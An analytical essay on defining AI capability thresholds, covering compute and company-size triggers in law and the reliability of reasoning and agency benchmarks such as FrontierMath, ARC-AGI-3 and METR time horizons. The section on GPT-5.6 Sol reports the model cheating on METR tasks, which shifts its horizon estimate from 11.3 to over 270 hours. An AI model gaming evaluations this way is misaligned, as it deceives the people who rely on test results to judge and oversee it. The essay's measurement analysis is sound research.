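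Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but not about safety. Thompson argues that AI's dangers can emerge without even its developers knowing, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, including stopping companies from selling models that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such measures restrict people before any harm has occurred, place the burden on toolmakers instead of criminals, and often bypass the normal process of lawmaking. They also doubt that restrictions would hold. Nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and rival states can match the best models within months.

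Supporters of thresholds can use part of this argument. If rivals catch up within months, those months are valuable, and a threshold marks when defenders should start using them. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about voluntary government tests before release, which they consider a mild intervention that could give defenders more time. Their approach therefore differs from safety frameworks mainly in what should follow from a high capability level. They would put more effort into protecting hospitals and power grids, and less into withholding models.

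They also make an exception for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. In 2025 they wanted early warning of it because it might produce sudden effects. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk from July, Narayanan said their framework was correct "unless and until" there was such a discontinuity. He still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

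After Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude leads, Narayanan argued that automating every research task would still leave people with the work that is hard to specify as a task. He thought this bottleneck helped people keep control. A closed loop with no people in it would remove the bottleneck, and he called such a loop "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than compute or harm thresholds.

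This target differs from the companies' thresholds for AI research, most of which measure speed or the replacement of staff. Suppose one laboratory automates 95% of its research tasks and triples its pace, but people still choose each project and review the results. Another is slower but lets its systems choose, run and approve their own experiments. The first laboratory would cross a speed threshold, while the second would cross Narayanan's. His is also a threshold, but it concerns how a company organises its research rather than what a model can do.

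The argument from slow adoption would be much weaker if AI systems could do the work of adoption themselves. Electricity couldn't redesign factories to make better use of it, so its history doesn't settle how quickly AI would be adopted. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a common view among people who work on AI safety that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived and might compress a century of technological progress into a decade. He thinks it would be wrong to dismiss this view. If it is right, a high enough level of capability would be a milestone whatever it is called.

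### Training compute as a first filter

Training compute lets a regulator decide which projects to watch before there is a model to test. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) point out that developers can estimate it from the planned design and the amount of data. They add that developers have good reason to estimate accurately, because a large run may need tens of thousands of specialised chips and cost millions of dollars. A rule based on compute can therefore require strong security from the first day of training, early enough to prevent the theft of a half-finished model.

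Compute is also relatively easy to define and verify, according to *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET. Only rich companies can afford the largest training runs, so a high enough threshold automatically exempts small developers. When more training compute reliably produced better models, regulators could also track purchases of scarce chips and energy, roughly predict the next model's capabilities, and prepare for its risks, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025).

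Few supporters of compute thresholds think that compute alone should decide whether a developer may release a model. Koessler and colleagues regard it as a filter for identifying models worth examining, with capability tests then showing whether those models need stronger safeguards. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used compute in roughly this way. It required developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government and report their security measures and the results of adversarial tests.

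Compute limits became less reliable as a filter for capable models in September 2024. California's legislature had just passed SB 1047, which would have placed duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. (The governor vetoed it at the end of the month.) In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) illustrate the problem with OpenAI's release that month. Many people had expected the company's next major model to be far larger than GPT-4. Instead, it released the reasoning model o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's compute limit.

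A limit on training compute doesn't count the computing power a model uses to reason when someone asks it a question. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes two FLOP per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for a model with 100 billion parameters. A 500-token answer then takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, and an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10¹⁶. The second answer may be much better, but the training compute is the same for both. The limit also wouldn't account for a developer running a hundred small models together on one problem.

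More efficient methods also weaken the link between compute and ability. If methods improve threefold each year, an ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP of training takes about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. Chips also get cheaper, and ordinary companies begin to train models above the old limit. A fixed limit can therefore miss small but dangerous models while covering large ones that are no longer near the frontier. A regulator could keep updating the limit, but that wouldn't help with a model whose abilities come from something other than training compute.

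Compute is also becoming harder to measure. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models generated, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the computing power used to generate it should count. Suppose a final training run takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and generating the text took another 2 × 10²⁵. The model exceeds a 10²⁶ limit only if the computing power used for the text counts. The same question arises for failed runs and for models that keep learning after release, so two states could adopt the same limit and still disagree about which models it covers.

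These are serious weaknesses in a rule that has to sort dangerous models from harmless ones. They matter less in a rule that serves as a filter, provided that crossing the threshold leads only to tests and precautions. The developer of a large but harmless model would have to do some extra testing. Missing a small but dangerous model would be worse. Defenders of capability levels can fairly argue that only a test of what the model does would find it.

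### Duties that follow the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating the developer. In their sample wording, the law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research on broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and legislators could change it or count only spending on computing power.

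They compare AI companies to banks. A drug company can't usually make a pill riskier after shipping it, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank can turn a safe account into a dangerous one overnight by mismanaging its other business, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. AI is more like banking because the safety of a widely used model depends on continual monitoring and on security that an employee or a hacker could undermine at any time.

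Some dangers don't come from any particular model. A company might fail to protect a new training method, and a foreign government could steal it and build powerful models. The company might also hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures. Danger can also come from a combination of models. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer's most powerful model is a skilled agent with no secret knowledge about biological weapons, while a much weaker model has that knowledge. Testing either model alone might reveal no serious problem.

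Regulating companies also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and modify their systems, and a law that requires a safety report for every new model has to specify how large a change makes a model new. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, a company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found. It might also have to report between those dates if it made a decision likely to increase capabilities substantially.

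Their strongest argument against capability levels in law is that if finding a dangerous capability subjects a developer to regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for it. This would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on the companies for much of what it knows about their models. A legislature could require the tests, but it would have to use company size or training compute to decide which developers must run them, since it wouldn't yet have the results.

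One of the two main objections to a trigger based on company size is that a company could try to avoid it by splitting $1.6 billion of research between two subsidiaries that each spend $800 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice in an industry with so few leading firms.

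Ball and Ramakrishnan find the second objection more troubling. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, the threat may come from developers well behind the frontier. A start-up that spent $50 million retraining a freely downloadable model for biology would fall far below a $1 billion threshold. They say they have no very good answer to the general problem, but they think special rules for the largest developers would still be needed, along with heavy investment in protecting infrastructure.

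A defender of capability levels could add that company size can be used to decide who should have duties, but not when a company should withhold a particular model. A developer that spends $5 billion a year may release a translation tool one month and an expert hacking system the next. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the duties would be, which could range from publishing information to inspections as strict as those for nuclear plants. Anything stricter than disclosure would probably need some standard for the models themselves, and they accept that part of the law may concern models. They also cautiously allow for extra duties on developers whose systems clearly show highly dangerous capabilities.

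### What lawmakers chose

Legislators have combined these approaches. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* observed in 2024 that industry and government had mostly agreed that the law should recognise a separate category for the most advanced systems. The main instruments define that category differently, and most leave developers to set the detailed capability levels.

| Instrument | Trigger | Main duties | Date | Who sets any capability level |
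|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Duties apply from August 2025 | The Act sets one general standard, relative to other models |
| EU Code of Practice | A developer with duties under the Act chooses to sign | Adopt a safety framework with measurable risk tiers | Published July 2025 | The developer |
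| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; the fullest duties also require over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | In force from January 2026 | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same compute and revenue limits | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | In force from January 2027 | The developer |
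| White House accord | A company chooses to sign | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed September 2026 | No common level announced |

Illinois has a frontier AI law, SB 315. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, three states have enacted statutes on frontier safety frameworks.

The EU AI Act comes closest to putting a capability level in law. It covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them, but its developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below that figure. Because the standard is relative, it doesn't specify what a model must be able to do, and it rises as the leading models improve.

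The Code of Practice requires a developer that signs it to define tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, including at least one tier above what its current model has reached. The developer can add other measures, such as estimates of risk. Requiring an unreached tier is sensible, because a company whose model had passed every tier would have no warning of the next danger. But two signatories may set their tiers at different levels of capability, and the Code has no common scale for comparing them.

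California's SB 53 matches a hybrid approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan had described a few months earlier, in which compute and company size together determine who is covered. A developer with $200 million in revenue that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP has to publish some information about it, but doesn't need the full safety framework. SB 53 counts revenue where their sample wording counts research spending, so a laboratory that spent $2 billion of investors' money on research and had no revenue would be covered by their rule but exempt from SB 53's fullest requirements.

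Expected harm has only a limited role in these state laws. California and New York define catastrophic risk by the number of casualties or the amount of damage, but neither limits how probable such an event may be. Koessler and colleagues' risk thresholds would also set a limit on that risk. California requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets them choose those thresholds.

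The law thus mostly requires developers to write their own capability levels. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This criticism is fair for the American state laws but less accurate for Europe, where the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, not only to publish how they do it.

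The choice is still open in Washington. The White House accord is voluntary and covers how companies govern themselves. Lawfare describes another option the executive branch is considering, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Developers could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. The organisation could write common capability levels and revise them faster than a legislature could. For now, according to ARI, the administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified, so a developer may be held to a level it can't know in advance.

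## Whether reasoning can be graded

In the fuller wording that the press reported, OpenAI's second level is the ability to do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. Altman said in 2024 that o1 had reached it. To check that, a tester would need a set of problems, people with doctorates to attempt them, the same rules about time and tools for both sides, and a pass mark. Each choice affects how hard the level is to reach. For example, a physicist with a doctorate may do no better than a bright teenager on a question about contract law, so the level is fairly low if the physicist has to answer questions from every subject, and much higher if each question goes to a specialist.

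Current models are far stronger than o1, so these details may no longer matter much for level 2, but they would still determine whether a model reaches any higher level.

### A cut-off on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, with the most difficult in Tier 4. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A model being tested may run Python code and must submit an answer that a program can check, often a whole number.

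A level defined in July 2025 as 90% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would have lasted about fourteen months. The best score that July was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a corrected version of the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, which works out to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private.

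Saturation isn't a fault in itself, since levels are meant to be reached. But once a test is saturated, anyone who wants a higher level has to build a new test and argue about where to set its pass mark. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) distinguishes two possible causes of saturation. Models have become more capable, and many test questions have probably ended up in their training data.

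FrontierMath gives some reason to worry about the second cause, because OpenAI funded it and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. A leak should have produced the opposite pattern. The result is mildly reassuring, though the numbers are small (7 problems solved against 11).

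#### Errors in the problems

The original test also had many errors. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked them, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, so 19 of the 50 were faulty. If every fault made the grader reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%, and no model could have reached the 90% level through correct answers alone. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38% would have meant that it solved about 61% of the sound problems. These figures are the worst case, since some of the faults may have been less damaging.

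Smaller corrections can also move a model across a threshold. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found a grading fault in one Tier 4 problem and a misstatement in another, and changed several models' scores. Together, the two problems were worth about four percentage points.

### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 instead tests reasoning with simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal and plan. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for Astra with two harnesses and six settings of reasoning effort, four of which are shown here.

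| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what they keep between requests. The Standard harness keeps only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, and it summarises the history when it gets too long ("compaction").

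OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes an official harness that discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

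According to ARC Prize, the Standard result shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter result shows how well a model does with the memory features its own developer designed for it. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface. The Provider Adapter result seems more relevant to claims about what customers can do with a product, and it lets models remember their earlier thinking, as people do. The Standard result is fairer for comparing companies.

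If a level were set at 90%, Astra would reach it with one harness and miss it with another, so the definition would need to name the harness. OpenAI's phrase "no tools" wouldn't be specific enough, because a summary of earlier reasoning could be called either a tool or a memory, though memory seems the more natural description. A third harness included a code interpreter, which is plainly a tool. Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planners in that harness, and ARC Prize treats those results as the joint work of the model and its tools.

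Scores from different harnesses are easily confused. A widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the Standard harness and Astra had not. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains the difference and admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain. A software vendor has since claimed, in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, that its harness raised Claude Opus 5 from an official 30.16% to almost 100%. Nobody independent seems to have confirmed this. If it is right, a good harness can matter more on this test than the choice between leading models.

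### Which people, and under what conditions

What counts as reasoning "as well as a person" also depends on which people are tested. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. They attempted about nine games each session, or roughly ten minutes a game, without a scratch pad or code tools. The human baseline for each level of a game is the median number of actions among the players who finished that level.

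This definition leaves out the people who gave up. Suppose ten people try a level and four finish, in 40, 50, 70 and 100 actions. The baseline is 60. A model that needs 65 actions falls short of the baseline, even though it did better than eight of the ten people.

Now suppose the organisers allow more time, and two slower players finish in 150 and 200 actions. The median rises to 85, and the same model beats it comfortably. Giving people more time has made the human standard easier to meet.

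The exclusion also helps explain why ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%. These figures can both be true because a game counts as solvable if some people solve it. A model that scores 50% is far below "human level" if the term means 100%, but slightly above it if the term means 48%.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it learns these games at least as efficiently as the members of the public who finished them. The result doesn't show how Astra compares with people with doctorates, since they weren't the comparison group.

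FrontierMath has the opposite difficulty because its problems suit specialists. Most people with doctorates are not mathematicians and would presumably solve nothing on Tier 4, so Astra clearly beats the typical doctorate holder there. To show that Astra meets OpenAI's level 2 more generally, a tester could write new problems in perhaps twenty subjects, give each problem to several people with a doctorate in that subject, and have the model attempt them under the same rules. If the people can't run code, the model shouldn't be able to either, which rules out the usual FrontierMath set-up.

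### Strong and weak results from one model

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, thinks the classic reasoning test is obsolete. In Epoch's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), he describes it as a set of text-only tasks that are easy to mark, take experts a few hours and are still too hard for AI. He advises giving up at least one of those features. One option is to set problems that no human has solved, although such a test has no human pass mark.

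*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) takes this option. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt at each, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours.

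Astra, which had almost completed FrontierMath Tier 4, solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%) on this mathematics test, and four other leading models solved none. This is no evidence that Astra is below doctorate level, since hardly anyone with a doctorate could solve one of these problems in 16 hours. FrontierMath Tier 4 was too easy to show the limits of Astra's ability, and this test was nearly too hard to measure it. A cut-off between the two levels of difficulty would have been more informative, but neither test has one.

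The 3% also depends on the budget. Astra disproved a third conjecture at a cost of $405, which would have raised its score to 4%, but it had more to spend than intended because the harness charged it at an older model's prices. Epoch made further, less systematic attempts with larger budgets and altered set-ups, and the total reached 5 of 68, or 7%, after it had spent over $220,000.

The requirement to use Lean probably lowers the scores too. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model's earlier disproof of another Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines in Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, with many of the solutions coming from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Epoch's list includes solutions from any source, but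 only those from its official runs, such as Astra's two, count towards a model's score.

The unevenness is clearer outside mathematics. In OpenAI's launch tables, Astra came last among the models compared on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic subjects. Burnham's colleagues laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appeared. In May 2026 the best models got about 40% right. The task doesn't require a doctorate, and the staff's informal trials suggested that people could do it in well under half an hour.

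### Reworded and altered problems

A model might also do well because it has learned a familiar type of question, and then fail when the wording changes. For example, when researchers wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, models' scores fell significantly, probably because the original questions were in the training data.

Evidence about the models of 2026 is more anecdotal. Burnham reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly fails his favourite GSM8K question, and that some models recommend walking to a nearby car wash to have the car cleaned. He compares such mistakes to human cognitive biases. People also get his GSM8K question wrong, and he finds that examples are getting harder to find. Models have come close to the average human score on SimpleBench, a collection of roughly similar questions, over about a year and a half.

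Scores can still fall sharply on new problems. Astra scored 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench but 39% on the version that OpenAI rebuilt with newer flaws. The new flaws may simply be harder to exploit, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the model being less familiar with them. A better experiment would change only the names, numbers or irrelevant details of each problem. If a model solved 90 of 100 originals and 70 of the 100 altered copies, most of the 20-point gap would be due to familiarity with the originals. Few controlled results of this kind seem to exist for the newest models.

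The Erdős results are some of the best evidence that Astra isn't merely recalling answers, because nobody had published a solution to any of the conjectures. But Adamczewski and Bloom caution that an open problem may need only a small adjustment to existing methods that everyone had missed.

### Whether the tests measure reasoning

A test may measure something other than reasoning even if it has no errors and everyone agrees on the harness and the comparison group. "Construct validity" is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well researchers establish it.

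They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, narrowed them with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. The experts recorded how each paper defined the ability its benchmark tested, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its conclusions.

Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks. Nearly all the papers, whatever their subject, had at least one weakness. About 78% of all the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. About a third compared models with people.

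Some of the weaknesses directly affect claims about reasoning. For instance, school exams that forbid calculators use easy numbers, so a model's score on them wouldn't predict how it handles larger ones. GSM8K requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics but a weaker basis for claims about logical reasoning.

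When two reviewers read the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately. The review covered papers from 2024 or earlier and missed benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. It therefore doesn't show that FrontierMath or ARC-AGI-3 has the same faults, though Epoch's corrections suggest that expensive tests can have faults too.

For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but in the results they often didn't.

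Desai and colleagues then predicted models' individual answers, giving each model either one ability score for a pair of tests or a separate score for each test. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate scores improved accuracy by 0.011 when they paired a reasoning test with a knowledge test, and by 0.016 when they paired two reasoning tests. By this measure, reasoning tests differ from one another at least as much as they differ from knowledge tests.

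Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared answer format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject. High scores on several multiple-choice tests of "reasoning" may therefore partly reflect skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

These results don't show that models can't reason. One broad ability may raise scores on every test, and Desai and colleagues say they didn't adjust for that. But a company that announces a "reasoning" level based on such tests could just as well call it a knowledge level or a general level.

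### Rankings and pass marks

Defenders of testing can reply that a flawed test may still rank models correctly, especially if many tests agree. The evidence for this is good. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that when Epoch repaired FrontierMath, the models' scores all rose but their order stayed similar. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on most capability tests agreed with one another, whatever the tests were called. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on such agreement.

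The same repair shows why a ranking doesn't justify a pass mark. If three models score 50%, 60% and 70% on a faulty test and 70%, 80% and 90% on the corrected one, their order stays the same, but with a pass mark of 75% none passes the first version and two pass the second. Agreement among tests doesn't justify a pass mark either if the tests have similar faults, or if every tester uses a harness that discards the model's earlier reasoning.

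A ranking that places Astra above GPT-5 also can't show where someone with a doctorate belongs unless such people have taken the same tests. The gaps between scores don't have a fixed meaning either. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* gives the example of a maths test on which one person gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4. The first person's score is 50% higher, but that doesn't make them 50% better at mathematics.

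Even the ranking of models can depend on the subject. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026, Astra ranked first on Epoch's separate index for mathematics, with 170, but scored 164 on its index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

Rankings can support a cut-off defined by comparison with another model. A rule could take effect when a new model beats a named older one on most of an agreed set of tests, run with the same harness. Errors that affect both models alike would then largely cancel out. The EU AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models works on a similar principle. Such a rule would not show how a model compares with people who hold doctorates. To find that out, someone has to recruit those people, record the test conditions and repeat the comparison whenever the test changes.

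## Whether agency can be graded

A tester can usually mark the answer to a reasoning problem right or wrong. Agency is harder to grade, partly because people use the word for three different things: how long a task a model can finish, how much freedom its user gives it, and how much of a real job it does.

A level called "agent", like OpenAI's third, could refer to how much a model may do without approval, how long a task it can finish, or how much of a person's job it does. These can vary separately. If an accounting firm lets a model send invoices without anyone's approval, the model gains freedom but can't finish longer tasks than before. If the firm then switches to a stronger model that can close a whole month's books, it might give that model less freedom by having a partner approve every entry. Neither model does much of an accountant's job if the accountant spends most of her day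 talking to clients.

### How much freedom the user gives

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade autonomy in five levels according to the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts and summarises these levels.

| Level | The user's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Acts only on the user's commands |
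| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works together with the user, who can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work, but asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it fails, meets a risky step or needs permission |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything, while the user can only read the logs or switch it off |

A system's level is a poor guide to its ability. Feng and colleagues put Voyager, a program that plays Minecraft, at level 5, even though it runs on GPT-4, which can do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. They put the coding agent Devin at level 4 because it sometimes stops to ask for approval. A far more capable model would be at level 2 if its user preferred to edit its work along the way.

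The labels are also easy to misread because "consultant" refers to the user in this scale but to the AI in the autonomy scale of Morris and colleagues. A "consultant" system therefore leads the work on the first scale and waits for questions on the second. Researchers also disagree about whether any system has reached the top level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, holds that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

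A legal duty that began at level 5 would be easy to avoid, because a developer could add an approval button. If the user clicked "yes" every time without reading, the agent would be classified as level 4 but operate at level 5. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" as an unsolved problem.

Autonomy levels also don't measure how much an agent's actions can affect. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore uses one scale for who makes the decisions and another for the reach of the actions. An unsupervised agent that can only read a calendar will do little damage. An agent that can delete a customer database is more dangerous even if a manager has to approve the deletion, because approval doesn't make the deletion reversible.

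In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy, efficacy (the power to change the environment), goal complexity and generality separately. A driverless taxi, for instance, has a lot of autonomy and can do real harm, but it does only one kind of work. Separate grades describe an agent better than a single level does, though someone still has to measure each quality. Researchers have made the most progress on measuring the length of the tasks agents can complete.

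### How METR measures task length

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

METR begins by timing people with relevant expertise on each task. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, they earned bonuses for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached the eight-hour limit. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the length is 60 minutes. As in ARC-AGI-3, people who fail don't affect the baseline.

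Models then attempt the same tasks repeatedly, with no time limit. Their success rate tends to fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to this decline:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × log₂(H / t)))

Here P is the chance of success on a task of length t, H is the horizon, and k is how steeply P falls each time t doubles. When t equals H, the logarithm is 0 and P is 50%.

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data on 228 software tasks, finds that the time people take is a good guide to difficulty overall. But the relationship has a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes, so horizons in that range are harder to interpret.

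An agent's time horizon measures how long the tasks it can complete would take a person, not how long it can work unattended, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out. A model might finish a task that takes a person 16 hours in 40 minutes, or run all night and fail one that takes a person ten minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* blurs this distinction when it reports METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview as a finding that the model "could work for 'at least' 16 hours".

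### The choice of success rate

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% figure was a record, but the 80% figure was about the same as older models', so a scale based on 80% success would have shown almost no progress.

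A logistic curve through those two points has a k of about 0.41. It predicts that Opus 4.5 would complete 90% of tasks about 7 minutes long, 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether success rates fall exponentially with task length, as they would if a model had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task. On that assumption, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. Its actual 80% horizon was 27 minutes, so it failed at short tasks more often than a constant error rate would predict.

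The right success rate depends on what the level is for. A company that wants to hand over its payroll to a model needs a rate far above 80%. A hacker may need only 33%, because ten independent attempts at that rate would give a 98% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model may make the same mistake each time. A capability threshold for misuse should therefore use a lower success rate than a claim that a model can do somebody's job.

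### Where a 16-hour cut-off would put GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published three estimates of the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ in how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. For a person working eight hours a day, five days a week, that ranges from about a day and a half of work to more than six and a half weeks.

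If the cut-off is 16 hours, Sol falls below it on the first estimate and far above it on the other two. The rule would have to specify how to score cheating, and the best choice depends on the rule's purpose. Someone who wants work done would count a cheated task as a failure, because she didn't get what she asked for. But if the concern is hacking, finding a way around the test may be better evidence of danger than passing it honestly.

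Sixteen hours is also about the limit of METR's reliable measurements, as METR said in May. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's fitting rule and leaves out models with longer horizons. The suite had few tasks long enough to test such models, so a few results could change an estimate substantially. Even for Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's range was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data.

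Long tasks are expensive to add to a test. If three experts each spend 160 hours on one task at $100 an hour, timing that task costs $48,000, and some of the experts may fail. Because METR's original timings stopped at eight hours, the length of any longer task has to come from an estimate or a different procedure.

In November METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that measurement is becoming more difficult. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays these results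 from MIT Technology Review, also reports continued exponential progress on some abilities. A model may therefore have a time horizon of days on work that a program can check and still be a poor judge of which work to do.

### Doubling times

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's revised figures from January 2026, based on a larger set of tasks, show how much this rate depends on the starting year.

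| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 to January 2026 | 196 days |
| 2023 to January 2026 | 131 days |
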